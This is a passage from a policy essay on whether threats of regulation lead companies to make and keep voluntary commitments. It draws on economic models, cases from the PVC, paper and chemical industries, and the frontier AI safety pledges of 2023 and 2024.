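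A threat can also fail because a mandate becomes more likely even for companies that behave well. Suppose a scandal at an unrelated company raises p1 from 0.1 to 0.3, while p0 stays at 0.5. Keeping the promise is now worth only 20, so the company drops it, even though officials sound at least as determined as before.

Drawing on ten case studies, the legal scholar Guy Halfteck argued in *Legislative Threats* (2006) that every such threat contains an implicit promise that legislators will forgo the law if, and only if, companies meet their demands. In the illustration, the threat keeps p0 high and the promise keeps p1 low. Companies have to believe both, and the promise may be harder to make credible, because today's legislators can't bind their successors.

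Halfteck listed three things that can make a threat credible: legislators' prior commitments, their reputation, and their emotions. Emotion matters because an angry legislator may press ahead with a new law after a company breaks its promise, even when a calm one might decide it wasn't worth the trouble. Halfteck also included unspoken threats that companies merely anticipate. He thought that threats controlled conduct effectively, but he objected on constitutional grounds to governing this way.

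### How companies can weaken the threat themselves

Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of a law as given, while Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator influence it. In their model, the regulator has to gather evidence and persuade legislators, and it puts in more effort the more the law would improve on what companies already do. Each voluntary step by a company reduces that improvement, so the regulator puts in less effort and the law becomes less likely.

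Whether this harms the public depends on what the regulator can do next. If it can only seek a law, early restraint leaves society better off. The regulator saves some effort, and if the law fails, the public still benefits from whatever the company did voluntarily. If the regulator can negotiate an agreement, early restraint makes the outcome worse. The company takes a modest first step only when it faces a tough negotiator, to weaken the threat behind the negotiation. It then cuts less pollution in total than if it had waited.

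This result depends on the assumption that the regulator's effort changes whether a law passes. When Fleckinger and Glachant instead assumed that a law was certain to pass without an agreement and that effort affected only its strictness, voluntary restraint no longer made society better or worse off. For AI, the first assumption seems more realistic where the dispute is over whether to have a law at all.

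Restraint may weaken the threat of regulation, which also makes it harder to test whether companies keep promises only while the threat continues. If a law becomes less likely after companies make commitments, the commitments may be part of the reason. Officials who are satisfied by a promise turn to other problems, and the company then has less reason to keep it.

Companies can also weaken a threat by lobbying, so a threat works best on companies that can't cheaply persuade the legislature to drop it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the probability of a law as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In the illustration above, a company that keeps its promise pays 40 on average: 30 for the promise and 10 for the remaining chance of a mandate. Suppose spending 10 on lobbying would cut the chance of a mandate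 after a broken promise from 0.5 to 0.15. Breaking the promise and lobbying would then cost 25 on average, which is less than the cost of keeping it.

### Why a slow threat is weak

A company that breaks a voluntary agreement saves money immediately, but the law that punishes it may take years to pass. Glachant (2004) models this delay in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, because almost no voluntary agreements are legally binding. The regulator's only sanction is to start the legislative process after the company has failed to comply. The company therefore weighs the cost of complying now against the later costs of the law and the lobbying over it, which it discounts.

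Under the strong threat in the table, keeping the promise is worth 40 and costs 30. If the delay reduces the weight of the future mandate by more than a quarter, the company breaks its promise. It may even sign an agreement it never intends to keep, just to postpone the law. Glachant called this a "delaying" strategy.

A company that plans to delay will readily sign an agreement under a threat of regulation, so adoption will look like a success. The problem affects whether companies keep their promises more than whether they make them, which is a reason to distrust signatures as evidence of restraint. Glachant found that if companies always kept their agreements, an agreement would always do better than a law that lobbyists had weakened. When companies could break their agreements, neither option was always better. A legislature that gives in to lobbyists passes weak laws, and the threat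 of a weak law gives companies little reason to keep an agreement.

Delay matters more in AI than in most industries these models describe. An AI company that believes the next two years will decide who leads the market may care very little about a mandate that would take three years to pass. Governments could respond by preparing the law in advance or giving an agency the power to issue rules quickly, so that a broken promise has consequences within months.

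### Why one company may leave restraint to the others

The discussion so far has covered a single company, or an industry that acts as one. When a government threatens an entire industry, each company would prefer that the others restrain themselves. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied this problem with an example of two identical companies that emit ten units of pollution each. The regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16. If the companies don't do this voluntarily, the regulator will impose a tax of $4 a unit, which would leave each with a profit of $64. If both cut two units, each earns $96. If one cuts all four units, it earns $84 and the other earns $100.

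Only one company cuts its pollution in this example. It would rather be in the other's position, but if it stopped, the tax would be imposed and its profit would fall from $84 to $64. The other company has no reason to help, because helping would reduce its profit from $100 to $96. Dawson and Segerson showed that the same logic holds with more companies. The smallest group whose members still earn more by cutting pollution than by facing the tax can always meet the target, and the remaining companies free-ride.

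More ambitious demands can lead to no restraint at all. If the regulator wants a total of 12 units, a company acting alone has to cut eight and earns $36, the same as it would earn under the higher tax this target requires. If each company expects the other to do nothing, both may wait for the tax.

Free-riding therefore doesn't always make a voluntary agreement fail, but Dawson and Segerson's result depends on a precise target and a regulator that is sure to act if companies miss it. Under those conditions, each member of the smallest group that can sustain the agreement knows that leaving would end it. AI companies have no agreed numerical target, and one company's conduct may have little effect on what a legislature does.

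Suppose five AI companies are in the position described in the table, and their promises contribute equally to reducing the chance of a mandate from 0.5 to 0.1. If all five keep their promises, each pays 40 on average, compared with 50 if none does. But if only one company breaks its promise, the chance of a mandate rises to just 0.18, which costs that company 8 and saves it 30. Every company faces the same calculation, so all five break their promises and end up worse off.

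Officials can counter this by announcing that they will legislate as soon as any one company breaks its promise. Each company's conduct would then change the chance of a mandate by the full 0.4, and keeping the promise would again be worth 40. But a government may not be willing to impose a law on four careful companies because a fifth slipped. If it is, the fifth company gains a great deal of influence over the others. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), Manzini found a "toughest firm principle", in which the company most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the agreement between an industry and its regulator. Threats against individual companies avoid this problem. Each of the power plants that Keohane and colleagues studied faced its own risk of a lawsuit and gained nothing from a neighbour's good behaviour.

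Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, found similar problems with promises to publish information. In their model, two companies compete for investors' money while a regulator considers forcing them to disclose more. The companies mostly disclose just enough to avoid regulation. Often this works only if one company discloses more than the other, and since the less open company does better, neither may want to be the more open one. Suijs and Wielhouwer mention hedge funds as an industry that failed to avert regulation by becoming more transparent. But they conclude that sometimes disclosure by a few market leaders may be enough, without the rest of the industry.

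That last conclusion is less reassuring for frontier AI. A factory that cuts its emissions by four units instead of two makes up for a neighbour that does nothing, but an AI company can't make up for a rival's dangerous model by testing its own twice as thoroughly. Restraint by a few market leaders might satisfy legislators even if the greatest danger came from someone else.

### When restraint means losing a race

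Competition makes the cost of restraint depend on what rivals do. An AI company that spends months on safety tests loses little if everyone else does the same, but it may lose the market if they don't. Suppose that keeping a promise costs each of five companies 30 when all of them keep it, and that the cost rises by 15 for each rival that breaks it. If avoiding the threatened regulation is worth 40 to each company, all five can keep the promise. But if one breaks it for any reason, the cost to the others rises to 45, and they break it too.

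A race can also make companies less afraid of a threatened law. The law would force rivals to run the same tests, so a careful company might prefer it to being careful alone. That company would have no reason to forestall the law and may even ask for it. The threat still works on companies that expect to gain by cutting corners.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race of this kind between pairs of teams. At each step a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and tied teams share it. A team that skips precautions raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The 100 simulated teams tend to copy whatever strategy is doing well, rather than planning ahead as a real company would.

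The outcome depends on how much faster careless teams are and how likely carelessness is to cause a disaster. If careless teams move one and a half times as fast, the difficult cases are those where the chance of disaster from carelessness is between about 33% and 78%. All teams would then do better if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads because careless teams win races. If disaster is more likely than that, caution spreads by itself. If it is less likely, teams do best as a group by taking the risk, and punishing every careless team would make them worse off.

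Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to be safe. A promise took effect only if both teams made it. If one team broke its promise, the other could slow it down, but doing so also slowed the punisher. In part of the difficult range, the most successful strategy was to be safe with teams that had also promised, punish those that cheated, and race against everybody else. Promises made carelessness rarer in the difficult range than punishment alone did, especially when punishment was inefficient. They also left teams free to take risks openly when the danger was low. But when punishment slowed both teams equally, some teams made promises and broke them. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

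Here a sanction falls directly on the company that broke its word, so companies can't free-ride on the restraint of others as they can under an industry-wide threat. The results also suggest that the punisher doesn't have to be a state. However, AI companies can't reliably detect that a partner has cheated or slow it down, as teams in the model can. Han and colleagues propose legal contracts to hold companies to their promises, which would make the arrangement depend on courts even if it didn't depend on a threat of new law.

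The model is least convincing on how much risk is acceptable. It assumes that a disaster wipes out the careless team's own gains but does not harm outsiders. As a result, when careless teams are one and a half times as fast, skipping precautions counts as good for society at a 30% chance of disaster. Ignoring harm to outsiders may be reasonable when the risk is a product that flops, but not when an accident could kill people who had no part in the race.

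## What happened in other industries when the threat was strong, weak or withdrawn?

Paper, plastics and chemical companies have all made voluntary promises, and researchers have compared those promises with what the companies then did. The models predict that companies will make promises when threatened with regulation, and that the promises will weaken when the threat does, unless keeping them pays for itself. The evidence mostly supports the first prediction, though in one well-documented case a threat caused an almost finished agreement to collapse. The evidence on whether companies kept their promises as the threat weakened is more mixed, partly because the state hardly ever withdrew completely.

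### Why companies made promises

The most direct evidence comes from *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008), which used 46 interviews to compare six cases of self-regulation in the European PVC and paper industries. PVC is the plastic in many window frames, pipes and cables. Critics objected that it contained additives such as lead and cadmium and that hardly anybody recycled it. The paper industry's main promise was to recycle more paper.

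Officials had threatened legislation before every agreement except the British PVC industry's. That exception shows that a threat isn't strictly necessary, but the other agreements support the view that companies usually adopt self-regulation because they expect a law otherwise.

A promise that follows a threat may have another cause. Interviews help, because the people involved can explain what worried them at the time, but managers' accounts of why a company acted aren't always reliable. Threats are also hard to measure, because their strength depends on how likely managers thought a law was, and nobody recorded that. A larger problem is that Héritier and Eckert looked mainly at agreements that companies reached. Such cases can show that agreements usually follow threats, but not that threats usually lead to agreements, because they leave out the threats that companies ignored.

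An American programme called 33/50 offers a much larger sample. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, compared with 1988. Nobody could enforce these targets. The agency eventually invited 10,167 companies. Only 1,294 joined, about one in eight, but they accounted for 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

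Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied 325 manufacturers, about half of which had joined the EPA's voluntary pollution-reduction programme. A company that had recently faced enforcement action under the Clean Air Act was about 12 percentage points more likely to join than a similar company that hadn't. Companies with more past inspections were also more likely to join. These companies probably hoped that officials would treat members more leniently. The EPA had publicly denied that it would, describing the programme as "enforcement neutral". But Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995, membership had reduced a plant's chance of facing enforcement action by 44%. It had also reduced inspections by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model.

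Like the power plants that Keohane and colleagues studied, these companies were responding to existing laws, and each earned its own reward. The programme is therefore better evidence of what governments can do with powers they already have than of how companies respond to a bill that may never pass.

Innes and Sam did find some sign that companies wanted to forestall stricter laws. Companies in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more likely to join, though the motive could also have been local goodwill. The hope of attracting green customers doesn't seem to have mattered much, since companies that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than others.

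### How a threat broke up an agreement on freight containers

*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes a credible threat that produced no agreement, a kind of case missing from Héritier and Eckert's sample. Meyer used 18 interviews to reconstruct an attempt to standardise freight containers within Europe. International shipping containers waste space when they carry the pallets that European warehouses use, so European road, rail and barge operators had developed their own containers, which often didn't fit one another's equipment.

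Companies that combine road and rail transport had the most to gain from a common design. They met in a technical committee of CEN, the European standards organisation, and in May 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement. The new container would hold up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international one held at most 25. Consultants later estimated that it could cut logistics costs by about 2% on journeys of 400 kilometres or more.

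In 2003 the European Commission tried to speed up the process by proposing to recognise the design as an official European standard. Use of the standard would have been voluntary, but the Commission hinted that it might later compel companies to use the design or subsidise those that did, and it refused to say which. The industry took the hint seriously because the Commission had broad powers over transport and a reputation for imposing rules.

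Road, barge and short-sea operators that had stayed away from the committee because taking part was expensive now joined to change the standard or stop it. Barge operators complained that many of their vessels would fit only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four, and so would lose a quarter of their capacity. The consensus collapsed and CEN never held a vote, although the usual theory predicts that the committee would have finished its work at this point. Deep-sea shippers persuaded the European Parliament to make the container narrow enough for their ships, but then it no longer suited the pallets. The Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the proposal after one round of discussion, and the Commission withdrew it in March 2008.

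Meyer concluded that the theory exaggerates how much companies want to avoid laws. The road-rail companies might have welcomed a law, since it would have forced everyone else to use their design. Meyer also argued that small groups often reach agreement only because the companies that would object haven't bothered to take part. A credible threat of legislation gives those companies a reason to take part, and they can appeal to ministers and members of parliament while the law is being made.

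This case is an exception to the rule that credible threats produce self-regulation, but the threat was unusual. The Commission was threatening to impose the design that the committee had chosen, which would not have punished the committee, and the barge operators had nothing to gain by letting the agreement through. By contrast, almost all the pumpers in California's West Basin dreaded the cut they faced, so they had a common interest in settling. The container agreement may also have been weaker than it looked, since six years had passed without a final version before the Commission stepped in.

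The case suggests that governments should avoid threatening to turn one AI developer's safety framework into law for everybody. That developer might be delighted, and competitors that had ignored the framework would have good reason to attack it.

### Whether PVC and paper companies kept their promises

The agreements in Héritier and Eckert's cases forestalled legislation, so only a weak threat remained while the companies carried them out. The paper industry still met its target of recycling 56%, but the PVC industry fell far behind. Because both industries faced a weak threat, Héritier and Eckert attributed the difference to market incentives. Recycling paper was profitable, while recycling old PVC offered much less commercial return.

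In 2000, the PVC industry promised that by 2010 it would recycle an additional 200,000 tonnes of used PVC a year. It had reached only 38,800 tonnes in 2005, but it later caught up. Héritier and Eckert published their article before the deadline, when the promise still seemed to have decayed after the threat faded.

The table's 2006 figure comes from MHW Magazine's *Vinyl 2010 doubles PVC recycling for second year*, and the 2008 figure from Plastemart's *Europe's PVC industry on track to achieve Vinyls 2010's Voluntary Commitment*. The rounded 2009 figure comes from EUWID's *Vinyl 2010 raised recycled volumes of waste post-consumer PVC to 260,000 tonnes* (2011). The final total comes from *Progress Report 2011* (2011) by Vinyl 2010, the body the industry set up to carry out its commitment.

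| Year | Used PVC recycled (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 38,800 |
| 2006 | 83,000 |
| 2008 | 194,950 |
| 2009 | about 190,000 |
| 2010 | 260,842 |

The accounting firm KPMG audited the 2010 total, which was about 220,000 tonnes higher than in 1999, so the industry beat its target by roughly 10% despite a recession. The earlier figures may not be strictly comparable, because at least the 2006 figure counts only what passed through the industry's own projects. Even so, the 2005 shortfall was clearly a delay rather than a broken promise.

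There are several possible reasons for the recovery. Europe had very little infrastructure for recycling PVC when the programme began, so even companies that meant to keep the promise were likely to start slowly. The promise was also easy to check, because it had a number and a date and the industry published an audited report every year. An independent monitoring committee included people from the European Commission and the European Parliament, who would have noticed a failure and could have acted on it. Meanwhile the EU was tightening its general law on chemicals, so PVC producers could hardly have believed that the threat was gone, even though it had weakened.

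Vinyl 2010's general manager claimed that the voluntary approach had reached important targets much faster than legislation could have, but didn't compare it with an actual law. The recycling promise wasn't very demanding, given that Europe used about 5.4 million tonnes of new PVC in 2010, although much of that goes into products that last for decades. The whole programme cost €6.64 million that year, in an industry with 13 resin producers and around 21,000 companies that turn PVC into finished goods.

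Getting those 21,000 companies to pay seems to have been hard. At the end of 2007 the industry created a foundation to collect their contributions more efficiently, and it published the names of those that paid. The foundation raised only €780,000 in 2010. This is consistent with many companies free-riding, though some may have been too small to contribute much.

Promises about additives went more smoothly than the promise about recycling. The industry had promised that by 2010 it would halve its use of lead stabilisers, which keep PVC from breaking down. It did so two years early, and by 2010 it had cut its use by 75.9% in the 15 countries that the original promise covered. Manufacturers mostly replaced lead with calcium-based stabilisers, so the companies that gave up one product could sell another. This fits the market-incentive explanation, although manufacturers may also have expected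 the EU to restrict lead.

The industry then launched a successor programme, VinylPlus (2011), which set a target of 800,000 tonnes a year by 2020 and reported 771,313 tonnes for 2019. A voluntary commitment with a modest commercial return can evidently last for two decades under a weak threat.

### What happened when nobody checked

The American chemical industry ran a much looser programme called Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main trade body, created the programme in 1989, when the industry's reputation was collapsing. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their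 waste and releases, but not by any particular amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. Antitrust law also limited how far it could punish members.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared them with those expected from a plant of the same size and line of business. Releases from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies. In the simpler comparisons members improved more slowly, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between companies. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, but members did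 not.

Members also released more toxic material than similar companies at the start. King and Lenox suggested that poor performers could use membership as cover, because outsiders couldn't tell which members worked hard at the codes and which ignored them. This may be true, but many members had joined the association before the programme existed, and were enrolled because the association made Responsible Care compulsory. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

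King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, shows that concern for a shared reputation was too weak to make members do more than nonmembers. King and Lenox pointed out that a trade association can protect its industry's reputation by changing public opinion instead of reducing emissions. An industry body for AI could be tempted to do the same. The study doesn't isolate the effect of a threat from the state, because Responsible Care had no effective enforcement, public or private.

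The chemical industry later changed Responsible Care. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King described later research which found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic chemicals. The poor results from 1987 to 1996 therefore apply to a version of the programme in which companies assessed themselves.

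### Inspectors and self-policing

Innes and Sam estimated that companies in the 33/50 programme did more than their competitors, and that membership reduced releases by over 45% of what members had emitted in 1990. Between 70% and 85% of this effect came in the first year, and members then maintained the reductions but added little to them. The law behind the programme stayed in force throughout, so these results can't show what would have happened if the threat had gone away.

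Other economists have disputed the size of the effect. Khanna and Damon had estimated it at less than 19%, and Vidovic and Khanna found that it vanished once they allowed for changes over time. The effect is hard to measure because companies that were going to cut pollution anyway may have been more likely to sign up. Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the target chemicals fell by 59.3% among members and by 42.9% among companies that stayed out. Innes and Sam corrected for this self-selection statistically, but any such correction relies on assumptions about unobservable differences between companies.

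Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial plants kept their promises to find and report their own violations of environmental law. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through.

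So threatening a company may get it to make a promise but also make that promise less effective. A company that signs only to avoid punishment has little reason to do more than the minimum, much as the Colombian villagers began to calculate whether cheating was worth the risk once they faced a fine. Alternatively, regulators may have threatened the plants they trusted least, and a plant's past record reflects only part of what makes an inspector suspicious.

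Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence. Their findings make the reward in the 33/50 programme look risky. If inspections make companies keep their promises, rewarding a promise with fewer inspections takes away the reason to keep it. Members of 33/50 didn't let their pollution rise again before 1995, but four years is a short time to judge by.

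This kind of surveillance needs inspectors with a right to enter and a law for them to enforce, and a purely voluntary scheme for frontier AI has neither. A government could still obtain promises from AI companies by threatening them with a new law, but it would have trouble finding out whether the companies kept them.

### Which promises slip first

The evidence suggests that when the threat of regulation fades, promises that cost money and bring no commercial return weaken first. The formal models also suggest this. The paper industry kept its promise because recycling was profitable. PVC producers replaced lead ahead of schedule but fell behind on recycling.

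This prediction rests on a small number of cases, and the PVC industry's recovery shows that an industry can fall behind on a promise and still catch up. It probably helped that everyone could see the industry falling behind. The members of Responsible Care had promised no specific reduction, so they could do no better than their competitors for years without breaking a promise. Self-regulation should therefore weaken most where a promise is expensive to keep, unprofitable and too vague for outsiders to check.

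Some AI safety promises should survive almost any change in the political climate because they are profitable or cheap to keep. A company that protects its models from theft is guarding its own most valuable property, and publishing a safety report usually costs only a little more than it earns. Holding back a finished model because it failed a safety test is much more expensive, since the company gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival. If the threat of regulation weakens, companies are therefore likely to drop that promise first. This prediction would be wrong if they dropped the cheap and profitable promises first and went on holding back dangerous models.

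The timing will be harder to predict than the order. PVC recycling cost money every year, so any shortfall showed up in the annual report. But a promise to hold back a dangerous model could look sound for years after the threat of regulation fades, because nothing tests it until a company has such a model.

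## Were the first frontier AI commitments made under a threat of regulation?

Leading AI developers made their first joint safety commitments in July 2023 and May 2024, while officials in Washington, Brussels and later Sacramento were working on binding rules. That timing fits the claim that companies adopt commitments because of a regulatory threat. But American officials said that laws would follow even if the companies cooperated, so the threat depended little on whether they did. Companies also made some of their most demanding promises before anyone in government had asked for them.

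### From the Senate hearing to the White House

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal said AI companies should be legally required to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He added that the industry "doesn't have to wait for Congress". Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability.

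Regulation had support from both parties. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed three Democrats and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who backed a new federal agency for AI. But the threat wasn't yet very credible. Senator Richard Durbin said at the same hearing that Congress wasn't designed to deal with rapid technological change, and Fortune (2023) reported that day that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules. Federal agencies could act sooner because they already had laws to enforce. Two federal bodies had asked for public comment on how to govern AI by July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

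On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have staff and outside experts test new models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), including abilities such as helping to build weapons or self-replicating. They also promised to work towards sharing information about risks, to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other commitments covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what each model could and couldn't do, research on social harms, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

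Much of what the companies pledged required little of them. Pledges that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then released. The pledges had no deadlines or penalties, and none required a company to hold back a model that failed its tests. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that the pledges fell well short of bills already in Congress, and that the White House couldn't say when anyone would check on the companies' progress.

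Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety research and shared standards. They did so partly to keep the second commitment, which required each company to set up or join such a forum.

### From Anthropic's policy to California's veto

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities with every fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously, would need stronger security and safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't provide them in time, it would pause training or delay the model's release. OpenAI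 published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Meanwhile, the executive branch carried out part of its threat. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but did not require them to restrain their work. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *From Principles to Rules* that this requirement applied to systems more advanced than any that existed.

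Two days later Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The governments there signed a declaration about shared risks, and several companies published their safety policies for the summit at the British government's request. The government was not threatening to regulate them; Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate.

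The European threat was much more credible, because the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no sanctions. They got some concessions, but the deal negotiators reached in December still contained binding duties for the most capable models. EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024.

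On the same day, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France, defining which risks they would consider intolerable. Each company could set its own thresholds, but all of them promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The White House pledges had included no such joint promise.

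In the United States, California came closest to making such promises compulsory. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

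| Pledge | Date | Live threat |
|---|---|---|
| Seven companies accept the White House commitments | July 2023 | Bills in Congress, a promised executive order, EU AI Act under negotiation |
| Four companies found the Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | The same |
| Eight more companies accept the White House commitments | September 2023 | The same, plus a Senate outline for licensing AI developers |
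| Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | The same |
| Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | May 2024 | EU AI Act approved, US reporting rule in force, SB 1047 before the California legislature |
| Apple accepts the White House commitments | July 2024 | EU AI Act awaiting entry into force, US reporting rule in force, SB 1047 close to passing |

Every pledge in the table was made under a threat of regulation, so the dates alone can't show that the threats caused the pledges. The sudden progress in AI could have prompted both.

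### Forestalling a law or helping to write it

The White House did not officially encourage companies to think that signing the July 2023 pledges would forestall a law. It called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden promised executive action within weeks and said that managing the risks would take new laws. Halfteck argued that a legislative threat needs an implicit promise to drop the law if companies behave, but officials promised to pursue binding rules even though the companies had made the pledges.

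The companies may not have believed the threats of regulation. Axios suggested on the day of the announcement that opponents of tougher bills could use the pledges as a reason to go slowly, although a White House official insisted that legislation was still needed. A company that expected Congress to lose interest in legislating once it had the pledges would have had a good reason to sign. Congress passed no general AI safety law in 2023 or 2024, but the pledges may have had little to do with that. Congress had also failed to act on social media, as Blumenthal had complained at the hearing.

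There is better evidence that some companies wanted to shape the law. Altman had asked for licensing before Congress had a serious bill to forestall. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published two weeks before the White House announcement, argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and discussed giving regulators the power to punish developers or to license them. Its contributors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not speak for their employers. At Bletchley, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described policies like his company's as a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

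By mid-2024, informed observers thought that rules were coming anyway. Schuett and colleagues wrote that "the question is not whether frontier AI will be regulated, but how". In the formal models, such certainty removes the reward for restraint, but those models mostly treat the content of the law as fixed. In the invented example used earlier, a mandate costs a company 100 and keeping a promise costs 30. If the mandate is certain but would cost the company only 60 if legislators based it on the company's own policy, the promise saves the company 40, which is more than it costs to keep, even though it can't prevent the law.

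A company's wish to shape a law depends on the prospect of one, but legislators don't have to make the threat conditional on what companies do. That wish gives the company a reason to adopt a policy early and publicise it, but much less reason to keep the policy once legislators have settled the text or given up.

Some people disliked the idea of large companies helping to write the rules. According to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), some experts and smaller competitors feared that the proposed regulation would favour rich companies that could afford to comply. Altman's call for licensing could be suspected of favouring them too.

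SB 1047 tested the companies' stated support for regulation. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government, a convenient position because Congress was not passing any. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which is consistent with trying to shape the law rather than stop it. Wiener argued that his bill only asked companies to do the testing they had already promised to do. He was using the voluntary commitments to argue for legislation, so they were not forestalling it.

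### Promises that nobody in government had asked for

Some commitments are hard to explain by a threat of regulation. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. No legislature was considering such a requirement. The promise cost OpenAI nothing at the time, but a later decision by Anthropic probably did cost money. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT was released that November and dominated the market.

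Anthropic's policy of September 2023 is a less clear case. No bill then before Congress tied a pause in training to the results of specific tests. But eleven days before the policy came out, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had published an outline for licensing AI developers, and a regulator that can refuse a licence can stop a company more firmly than the company's own policy can. Anthropic's policy was more detailed than the legislators' proposals but not necessarily stricter, and Anthropic kept the power to change it.

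These cases suggest that some people in the companies sincerely believed AI was dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics replied that warning that a product is dangerously powerful is also a way to advertise it. Statements can't settle that dispute. Delaying a product is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement, and Anthropic delayed one before the threat of American legislation was serious.

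Companies may also have made commitments partly to attract researchers, but little of what they said at the time directly supports this. The best example is OpenAI's announcement of 5 July 2023, which promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and invited researchers to apply for jobs. No legislator had asked for this either. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and one of its leaders complained on leaving that the team had struggled to get computing power. A promise can evidently fail early, even under a threat of regulation, if the threat doesn't concern that promise.

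Reputation explains the White House pledges rather well, because most of them required little of the companies. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI spent over six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so OpenAI could meet the first commitment by continuing what it already did. In return, it could present itself as a responsible developer when its president appeared at the White House with other industry leaders. At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, which signed the pledges in September, said that her company depended on society for its "license to operate". She was describing public trust, though a company that loses it may also face new laws.

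The threat of regulation also does not easily explain why every signatory at Seoul signed. Two of them, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are from Abu Dhabi and faced no obvious prospect of strict rules at home. G42 did need American permission to buy advanced chips, so it had other reasons to reassure Washington.

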